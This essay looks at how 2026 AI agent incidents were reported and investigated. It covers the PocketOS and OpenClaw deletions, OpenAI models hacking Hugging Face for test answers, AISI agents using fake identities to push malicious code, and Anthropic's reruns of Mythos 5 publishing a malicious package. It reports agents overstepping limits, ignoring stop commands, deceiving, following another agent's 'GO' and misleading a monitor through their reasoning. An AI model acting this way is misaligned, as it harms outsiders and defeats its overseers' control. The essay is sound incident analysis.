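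The OECD's summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". But in both Crane's and the agent's accounts, the agent knew what the task was and chose a drastic way around an obstacle. The entry also refers to a decision to delete the entire database and its backups, although the agent wrote that it had meant to delete a staging volume.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is informative despite its headline about the confession. It explains the token and the backups, and includes Railway's confirmation that it had restored the data. It also warns, under the subheading "Confessing without understanding", that such text comes from patterns in training data and the conversation. Computing's headline describes the agent as going "rogue", but the line below it is about the cloud provider and the lost backups.

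Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot can't confess to anything and that nobody should expect one that has just played a part in a major mistake "to accurately apportion fault". The writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. That worry is reasonable here, because the customer had a full-access token on disk and a three-month-old backup.

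### An agent that claimed to remember

The PocketOS agent quoted its git rule in detail, including the examples, so the rule was very probably in its context window. The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, also claimed to remember a rule and wrote "I violated it". But that rule had probably dropped out of its context window, and Yue's question had just restated it. She would have learned more by asking the agent what instructions it had for her inbox.

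Yue had used the agent for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary to make room. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction" to do nothing until told.

The evidence that the rule was gone is good but incomplete. It is mainly Yue's own diagnosis, which fits the success with the smaller inbox. She did not publish the summary that replaced the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* suggests that a less precise version of the instruction may have survived. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could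 find but might have missed one.

The lost rule also can't explain why the agent carried on when Yue told it to stop. In the screenshots Willison describes, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out the inbox. Perhaps the software did not pass her messages to the model while it was busy. Other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", which none of her messages matched exactly. An engineer would need to investigate this second problem separately, but couldn't learn of it from "I violated it".

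The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file and promised not to repeat the mistake. According to Tom's Hardware, text in that file survives compaction, so this helps when an instruction would otherwise be lost. It does not help when an agent has the rule in its context window and breaks it anyway, as the PocketOS agent apparently did with the rule against guessing. If the mail software itself required Yue's approval for bulk deletions, it would protect her inbox in both cases.

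## The 2026 agent incidents in the news: the dispute over human terms

Journalists and Railway's chief executive called the PocketOS agent "rogue", a word the agent never used for itself. A few months later, the word was in headlines about larger incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Later that month, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organisations online. In most of the cases, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. OpenAI and Anthropic kept disclosing incidents into October, including some in which OpenAI agents got into government databases in Australia and the United States.

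The agent text OpenAI published comes from the agents' running reasoning and from messages they left for one another. The agents wrote it before anyone asked them for an explanation, so reporters had no statement like "I panicked" to quote in a headline. The human terms in the coverage came mainly from people, who then argued about whether such terms belong in news about software.

### Who said "rogue", "escaped" and "deceived"

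OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in on 21 July. Its blog post described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test but did not contain the words "rogue" or "escaped". In the New York Times, *OpenAI Says Its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library* (Conger, 2026) attributed "went rogue" to the company. Other papers also ran the story, including the Irish Times under the headline *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) cited the blog post as its source. Someone at OpenAI may have used the word "rogue" elsewhere. In January, journalists had reported a chatbot's reply as its company's admission, and this time they reported their own paraphrase as one.

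*The System From Nowhere* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a Wired headline in which the models "escaped containment". That phrase is the most accurate of the disputed terms, because OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the open internet. Cameron's version, that the agent "freed itself from confinement", also suggests that the agent minded being confined. Neither phrase would fit the British tests, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

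AISI's *Incident Report* calls what happened in those tests "unsanctioned" action. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes the clearest case. An agent created fake online identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours", but the headline's phrase was "a heap of deception". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) has a subheading that joins "went rogue" to AISI's quoted words, so a quick reader could attribute both to AISI.

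| Term | Who used it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Went rogue" | Reporters, some crediting OpenAI | Models broke into another company, and no person had told them to |
| "Escaped containment" | Reporters | Models meant to stay off the internet found a way onto it |
| "Cheat the evaluation" | OpenAI | Models looked for test answers on another company's servers |
| "Swarm", "collective" | The agents, then OpenAI | Separate runs shared notes and divided up the work |
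| "Forgot its initial qualms" | OpenAI | An agent objected to a step, then took it after another agent wrote "GO" |
| "Potentially deceptive" | AISI | An agent used fake identities and edited its earlier activity |

The last two OpenAI entries come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. Its language is more human than anything in the July statement. It first quotes "swarm" as the agents' word, and later uses the word without quotation marks.

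"Forgot" is the term most likely to mislead an engineer, because it suggests that the objection had dropped out of the agent's context window, as Summer Yue's rule about her inbox probably did. But the agent's next line of reasoning was "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", so it apparently mistook another agent's message for permission. OpenAI seems to have read it that way, since it plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would not help an agent that forgets. Saying that the agent "mistook the message for permission" describes it in equally human terms but leads engineers to the right repair.

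### The Associated Press's advice

On 23 September the Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook sets the usage of many newsrooms, said in a reminder on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). The AP told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics.

The advice dates from 2023, when the AP announced that it was adding a chapter on AI to its Stylebook (Fortune, 2023) and warned against giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, the May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent", which it describes as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution.

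The AP's coverage shows how hard the advice is to apply. Two months before the reminder, Newsday carried an AP story headlined *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The story quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objects to this framing. It also quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher, who said the agent "sort of thought to itself" about who would have the answers. An editor who follows the Stylebook could cut "thought" from a reporter's sentence, but not from an expert's quotation. It is also unclear whether the rule covers "rogue", since people call waves and planets rogue without supposing that they have minds.

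A month later, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli answered a reader who wanted to know what to write instead. She passes on the AP's suggestion that journalists describe what a system does and how well it works, name its makers, and mention the people it might affect. She also tells them to ask experts. To show that the usual terms are absurd, she describes a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password because an earlier hotel had used a surname and a room number. Nobody would write that the child had escaped containment. She says instead that the child had good pattern-recognition skills "and a ton of motivation". That is a good description, but motivation is a human characteristic, so the example is a stronger argument against melodrama than against mental terms.

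The AP's sentence also groups four verbs that need different evidence. Researchers can test, at least partly, whether a model understands a question by varying the question and checking the answers, but no such test settles whether the model feels anything. So a journalist could reasonably reject "panicked" and keep "misunderstood".

### Imagined motives and missing people

In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, a New York Times essay, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby (2026) criticizes a way of thinking that he says starts in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy. Researchers at Anthropic had compared models that learn to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who is branded as base and decides to live up to the label. Weatherby thinks that this comparison treats a program as if it had a soul, and that nobody can regulate AI sensibly on that basis.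 He does not object to every human term, however. He says that his dog loves him, and he doesn't mind addressing a chatbot as "you".

Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that "rogue" means deciding independently to do something prohibited. In the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, agents were collecting data from websites and turned to hacking techniques when they got stuck. Higgins sees no sign that anyone had forbidden this. He argues that journalists who call the agents rogue give OpenAI a way to avoid its duty to restrict them.

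Higgins's definition is useful because it can be checked case by case. It supports him on the British tests, where nobody had explicitly told the agents what was off limits online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports from the institute's technical paper. It supports him less on Hugging Face, where the agents got around a barrier OpenAI had built. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking the company was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. Higgins also supplies a motive himself when he suggests, without citing a document or witness, that OpenAI left hacking open because it wanted to see whether the agents would try it.

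Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of AI, focuses on what the headlines leave out. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Salvaggio, 2026), he gives three reasons for dropping the word "rogue" in the Hugging Face case: OpenAI had turned off safety mechanisms, set tasks that no model had ever solved, and left a route to the internet through software that fetched code for the models. He would ask which human decisions led the model to do it, rather than why the model did it. At the end of the year, in *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026), he still called 2026 the year of "rogue AI that wasn't".

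All three decisions are contributing causes, and OpenAI has measured how much some of them mattered. In a later experiment, running the models with the public ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could cut their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A headline that mentions only the models therefore leaves out a major part of the explanation. The July statement that reporters cited for "rogue" also explained that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, but the headlines omitted this.

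The most serious human failure became public in August, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. Readers could not have learned this in July, even from accounts that used better verbs to describe the agents.

Accounts that focus on people can also be wrong. In an essay on 16 August, Salvaggio wrote that OpenAI had chosen to test the model on a machine with a live network connection. OpenAI had already explained on 28 July that the test gave the models no direct internet access, and Salvaggio's second essay describes the arrangement correctly. An engineer who relied on the first essay would have tried to remove a direct connection that didn't exist and missed the flaw in the software between the models and the internet.

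A more important limit of his argument is that OpenAI's decisions can't explain why some copies of the model went ahead and others refused, since broadly the same decisions applied to every copy that took the test. Some copies read the messages about Hugging Face and refused to join in; one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." To explain the difference, an investigator has to look at what each agent had read and how it reasoned. Stokel-Walker reports a similar pattern in the British tests, where seven models made 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and the other five models took none. Some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have solved the task as intended. This weakens the explanation that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

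In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece published on 20 November by the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Chad Davis argues that journalists who attribute intentions, motivations and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat. This concern about frightening readers is separate from Higgins's concern about who gets the blame, since a reader can fear the models and still blame OpenAI. The two effects can also work together. Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy group EPIC argue in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* (2026) that human terms help companies both by distancing them from harm and by advertising how capable their products are.

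None of these critics offers evidence that readers who see "rogue" blame the company less. As with Grok's apology, the claim is plausible and an experiment could test it. Nearly all the July headlines did at least begin with the company's name.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing machines in mental terms, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, people calculate from its physical make-up. In the design stance, they rely on what it was built for, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what goals it has, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those goals.

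Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move from the state of its circuits, and few could predict it from its program. But an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and can see an undefended queen will predict that it takes the queen. Dennett thinks talk of beliefs and goals is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably, and that there is no deeper fact about whether the machine "really" believes anything. Many philosophers reject the second claim, but journalists don't need it, because the predictions are useful either way and don't imply that the machine feels anything.

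The Hugging Face case suits this approach well. After gaining internet access, the agents could have gone anywhere. Shea-Blymyer explains their choice of target by saying that the agent asked itself who would have the answers, and OpenAI likewise wrote that the models "inferred" that Hugging Face might host them. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answer but went on attacking Hugging Face for days. They had read a published version of the test's marking code, which also checked how a solver had found the answer, and they believed that theirs would fail. OpenAI's own version made no such check. This false belief explains why the agents continued, which a list of their commands would not. The explanation could be tested by telling the agents at the outset that the answer alone is enough and seeing whether they stop.

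That experiment is needed because both explanations came after the event, when it is easy to find a story that fits. Weatherby's example is better evidence. In the research that mentions Edmund, which Anthropic published in November 2025, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in other ways too. If this happened because cheating had cast them as wrongdoers, telling them in advance that cheating was allowed should break the link. When the researchers did this, the models still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Someone could restate this result as a fact about which kinds of text occur together in the training data. But the comparison with a character led to a fix that worked, which is a good reason to keep using it as a working tool, whether or not models have souls.

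Several people who work on AI objected to the AP's reminder. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. People use mental language all the time, he wrote, "without literal commitment". Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AIs "*clearly* think and understand". He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics.

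All three work for companies that benefit if the public thinks highly of their models, but that is no reason to dismiss their arguments. Rozenshtein's is the strongest. The AP can advise reporters not to write that a model understands, but it has no special authority to claim that the model doesn't understand. Shevlin's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a film's audience knows that Optimus Prime is made up, while readers of a story about a hack can't tell which verbs the reporter means literally. Ball's argument covers thinking and understanding, but not feeling or wanting.

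Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, gives a practical reason for not explaining the incidents only through human decisions. He told Stokel-Walker that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised, although the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. If he is right, a company can't make its agents behave better just by deciding to, and an account that covers only its decisions would make the problem sound easier than it is.

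Purely mechanical wording can also leave out whether an agent knew it was acting in the real world, which investigators need to ask and which is hard to state without words like "knew" or "understood". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the British institute wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent "understood" it was acting in the real world. The answer affects the remedy, because an agent that takes real people for part of a simulation needs better information about where it is, while one that knows they are real and carries on needs different training or much less access.

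*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay by Archer (2026) with Nobel Suhendra, raises a philosophical objection. It describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story already under way and can't step back to ask whether it has become absurd. On this view, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were not intelligent enough to question the task. The account is attractive for the agents that carried on after they had the answer, but it fits those that refused less well, since they seem to have questioned the task. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a refusal also extends the plot, but then no behaviour could count as evidence against their view.

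Not every human term meets Dennett's standard. "Looking for the test answers" does, because a reader can use it to predict where the agents would go next. "Rogue" expresses only disapproval and doesn't help a reader work out what the agents were after or what would have stopped them. "Panicked" could meet the standard in principle, if agents in some measurable state turned out to delete more data than agents that were not in it, but in July 2025 nobody had any such measurement for Replit's agent.

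### One headline, four ways

The New York Times headline "OpenAI Says Its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library" conveys that OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and didn't intend it. It omits the test, the reduced safeguards and the reason for the attack.

*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to describe what people build systems to do, and to assign agency to people. A headline that follows this advice might read *OpenAI Ran a Hacking Test With Reduced Safeguards and Breached Another Company*. It restores the human decisions, makes clear who should answer for them, and avoids giving the software a false motive. But it wrongly suggests that someone at OpenAI picked the target, or at least knew about the attack. It also omits the most newsworthy fact, that the models found their own way to a company nobody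 had mentioned to them.

A headline written from the intentional stance might be *OpenAI Models Broke Into Another Company to Find Answers to a Test*. It gives the reason for the break-in, and it is less frightening than "rogue" because looking up test answers is a familiar and limited aim. But it doesn't mention the safeguards, so Salvaggio's complaint still applies.

The two can be combined as *OpenAI Models, Tested With Reduced Safeguards, Hacked Another Company for Test Answers*. Bender and Inie rightly warn that rewording often makes sentences longer and clunkier, but this version, also twelve words long, is neither. It still ascribes a goal to the models, which the AP's advice seems to forbid, and it includes OpenAI's part in the incident. It is less dramatic and may attract fewer readers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) shows that a newsroom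 can avoid "rogue" even on the day of the news, though its headline explains neither the safeguards nor the aim.

Scientific American's phrase "heap of deception" is easier to reword. *AI Agent Used Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code in UK Test* describes the acts and lets readers decide whether they amount to deception. Saying that the system "generated text under invented names" would be stricter, but would leave out the volunteer who had to deal with it.

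### How often news writers use mental verbs

The dispute rests on the assumption that journalists constantly describe AI in mental terms. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues checked this in *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They searched for "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject of mental verbs such as "knows", "learns" or "needs" in the News on the Web corpus, which contains more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries.

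The researchers found fewer such pairings than they had expected. "AI" appeared most often with "needs" (661 times), and "ChatGPT" with "knows" (32 times). In context, many of the examples didn't make AI sound very human. "AI needs large amounts of data" resembles "the car needs petrol", and "AI needs to be regulated" is about what people should do. Others, such as a sentence saying that AI needs to understand the real world, came closer to describing a person. The researchers therefore treat anthropomorphism as a matter of degree, which counting verbs alone can't capture.

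The 661 cases amount to about one in every 30 million words, but most of those words come from articles unrelated to AI. It would be fairer to divide by the number of sentences with "AI" as their subject. Low counts may also partly reflect the AP's advice, which had been available to newsrooms since 2023.

The study can't show how journalists write about incidents. None of the headlines about Hugging Face or the British tests would have appeared in its results, because their subjects are "models" and "agents" and their verbs are "went rogue", "escaped", "hacked" and "attacked", which aren't mental verbs. Neither are "admitted", "confessed" and "apologised", which supplied most of the human terms in the stories about Grok and PocketOS. Incident stories are also a tiny share of everything published about AI, so the average would hardly change even if all of them were full of human terms. A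 count also gives equal weight to a phrase deep in a business report and a headline that several newspapers reprint.

A study of incident coverage would have to start from a list of incidents, collect every headline about each, and record each headline's grammatical subject, its verb and the source of any human term. It could then compare each headline with the company's statement to see how often reporters attribute a word like "rogue" to a company whose statement doesn't contain it.

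## Anthropic's 2026 investigations: explaining an incident from the full record

Outsiders had to piece together what happened at Replit and PocketOS from screenshots and company statements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests. These investigators had the complete transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They could also rerun the models under changed conditions and examine their internal activity. They used this evidence to correct an explanation that Anthropic had given six weeks earlier.

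### Taking the models at their word

In these tests, a model has to find secret text on a simulated network. The models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. On 30 July Anthropic reported the first three incidents, in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In their running reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic had accepted this.

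In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Lemkin and Crane had relied on confessions they asked for in heated conversations. The explanation in Anthropic's case was calm, unprompted and written before anyone knew about the damage, but it still misled the people who had built the models.

### What the log and the running reasoning established

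Anthropic used the logs to establish what the models had done and how many incidents there were. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In the worst case, a model called Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, most of them in an attempt to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It succeeded, and 15 outside machines installed the package. The log also shows that the model never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real, but it doesn't show why.

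The running reasoning contains a partial answer. In one step, Mythos 5 wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic found that, in its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question in the rest.

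To test whether the evidence was ambiguous, the investigators showed each tool result on its own to fresh instances of the same model, which judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses and found that the two groups did about equally well, but here the fresh instances did far better than the agent in the middle of the task.

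However, the difference between 1 and 79 per cent overstates the bias. The fresh instances had to answer the question, whereas the original could skip it. They also had not read the prompt, which had given the original good reason, at least at first, to expect a simulation.

The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor, a language model that Anthropic uses to check transcripts for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half.

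### Interrupting the agent with questions

The investigators also paused the transcripts at many points, inserted a question and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15 per cent. It fell almost to zero after the software compacted the conversation into a summary, and stayed there while the model published the package. After a second compaction, it rose to about 40 per cent. The evidence that the internet was real had grown over this period, so something else must have driven the answers. The sudden changes after each compaction suggest that the wording of the summaries was partly responsible.

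The models' answers also depended on how the investigators asked. When they presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers instead of 13. Opus 4.7's answers varied more. It had recognised that its target was a real company, yet when asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. An investigator who asked only one of these questions would have recorded either an honest misunderstanding or a confession, depending on which one they chose.

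Anthropic takes some comfort from such admissions. An unreleased research model, involved in another of the incidents, conceded at least partly every time it was asked that its reasoning had been biased, and two newer models admitted bias almost every time when shown the older models' transcripts. But the question to the research model already described how the model had explained away the evidence, which made it easy to agree. Models also accept blame for things that never happened. The investigators could have checked for this by making the same accusation about fair reasoning and counting how often the models still confessed.

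### Rerunning the incident with one thing changed

The investigators edited a transcript, let the model continue from that point, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. These reruns measure what the model does, so they don't depend on its reports about itself.

| What they changed | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | It mentioned that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11, but still acted outside the test in about 45 per cent |
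| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
| Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier |
| Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Opus 4.7 | It went on accessing the target about as often: 67 per cent, compared with 69 |
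| Added a notice that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Access fell to 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading |
| Offered a way to end the task without penalty | Research model | It always quit within four turns of losing its target |

The first row is the best evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it was convinced that everything was simulated, doubting this much more often should have made it attack less often, but it didn't. The second row limits that conclusion, because the model did abandon the original route when the evidence was unambiguous. Together, the rows suggest that the model continues as long as it can interpret the evidence in some way that permits it to.

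The research model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted, which the July report called the behaviour that Anthropic most wanted to see, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But when the investigators reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might still have stopped later. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred. The investigators don't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

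This method has weaknesses too. The reruns start partway through, so the earlier misconduct is in the context window and may encourage more of it. Another Claude model invents the tool results, and language models grade most of the outcomes. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

The investigators also examined internal activity, using a tool that generates a written description of what a model's activity seems to represent at a given moment. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the description included a sign that the environment was real. Elsewhere, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text. The tool can also confabulate, so its descriptions need checking,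 as the model's own explanations do. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and they add little to the case.

Anthropic still writes that it most trusts the reasoning a model writes as it works and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is strange, since the report corrects a mistake caused by trusting that kind of reasoning. Investigators needed the written reasoning to suggest what might have gone wrong, but the reruns showed how much the model's stated belief affected its actions.

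### The test environment and the model

Anthropic reports two kinds of cause. One is faults in the test environment. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the misconfiguration easily meets the definition of a contributing cause. Other faults in the tests made things worse. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. In one test, the target machine shut down after 24 hours, which left the research model with a task it could not finish. In another, the model tried to give up eight times, but a software fault kept it running.

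The other cause is the model's tendency to discount evidence that its surroundings were real and to keep going when its actions might do harm. That tendency would remain even if engineers repaired every test. The British tests help to separate the two causes because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in those tests. Internet access made those actions possible but can't explain them by itself, since the model had the same access in the other 34 runs.

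The tendency comes partly from a decision by Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that block the task for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting the block. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The investigators found no single root cause, and they don't know why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. But questioning the model would not have uncovered the decision about the exercises, because its context window contained nothing about it.

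A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the detailed examples came from ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. It again attributes the failures partly to the task and partly to the model. Clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some failures, but most were what the company calls persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. People give agents vaguely worded tasks every day, so better test prompts can't fully solve the problem. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits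 During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Is "reckless" any better than "panicked"?

Anthropic calls the second half of the model's tendency recklessness, which is also a human-like description. People usually call someone reckless for seeing a risk and taking it anyway, and the word carries blame. Anthropic defines it more narrowly, as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition includes nothing about feelings or character, and it doesn't require the model to be aware of the risk.

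If a model is reckless, signs of possible harm should not stop it. This was true of Mythos 5, which carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. It was only partly true of Opus 4.7, which ignored signs that its target was real but mostly kept away once it saw a notice that access was forbidden. "Did not check whether it had permission" therefore describes Opus 4.7 better than "reckless" does, and it suggests a different fix from the one Mythos 5 needs.

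Replit's agent didn't define "panicked", and nobody reran its session to see when the same behavior would recur. Without the reruns, "reckless" would be as useless to an engineer as "gross incompetence", Gemini's judgment of itself. An investigator could test panic in a similar way, for example by defining it as skipping checks after an alarming result and rerunning the session with an empty database and a normal one. If the agent skipped checks only when the database looked empty, the definition would have passed a test. But to tell panic from an ordinary error, the investigator would also need a measure of the model's internal state, such as the emotion vectors Anthropic has studied in Claude.

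### A second team, with the same model

AISI carried out its own investigation of the case in which Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The investigators took the summary of the conversation that the software had made just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the programmer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the programmer.

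After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Anyone who had interviewed the agent would have heard it judge the attack correctly and would have wrongly expected it not to attack.

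This seems harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reruns, in which one plain line kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while the AISI researchers put theirs in a long summary. The reminder about scope had also lost much of its effect after only three turns. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would often put such instructions in the system prompt or the user's request, so the result may not apply to instructions placed there.

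The researchers call the way the model justified itself "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology. As evidence, they listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the programmer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated, which made it acceptable to continue, whereas random mistakes would have pointed in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the "motive" is probably completing the task, but admit that this is difficult to analyse.

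They are also cautious about the apparent progress since Mythos 5. In 100 simulated scenarios, run many times, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs, so they may behave better in general or only when they notice a test. Anthropic's own simulation found a smaller improvement: Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so in about a third.

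### Who investigates, and which records they need

Anthropic investigated its own models and chose what to publish. Its July explanation put most of the blame on a faulty test environment, which suited the company. The September report made its product and training decisions look worse, so self-interest is less likely to have shaped it. *noze*, an Italian site, points out the contradiction between the two accounts in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. But The Next Web's article about the September report, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still states that the environment misled the model "and the model believed it".

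Others doubted the company's motives. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, mocked the July disclosure as a boast about how capable the models were. That suspicion may be reasonable, but it doesn't affect the reruns, which outsiders can partly check because Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript. The company also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. The AISI study is a useful second opinion but not fully independent. Its researchers worked closely with Anthropic, and the incident they studied happened in a test their own institute ran.

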